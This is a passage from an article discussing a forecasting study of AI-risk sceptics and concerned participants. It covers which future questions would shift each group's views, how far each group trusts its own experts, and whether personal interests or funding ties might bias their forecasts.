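Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say their risk estimates had halved. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast in response to those researchers, so learning the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement between a typical pair from the two groups by about 10%.

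Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants would have taken a change of mind among people they respected as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply following their friends. That inference is reasonable, but if each group listens only to its own experts, evidence that persuades one group may never reach the other.

There is much less evidence about personal interests. The reader who defended the sceptics suggested that safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right. The forecasts don't fit this very well, since six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised theirs.

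Money could bias people in either direction. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Safety researchers may depend on grants from people who share their worries, while employees of AI companies benefit if the public believes AI is both powerful and manageable. These ties are good reasons to ask who pays a forecaster, but they don't show that money has changed anyone's forecast.
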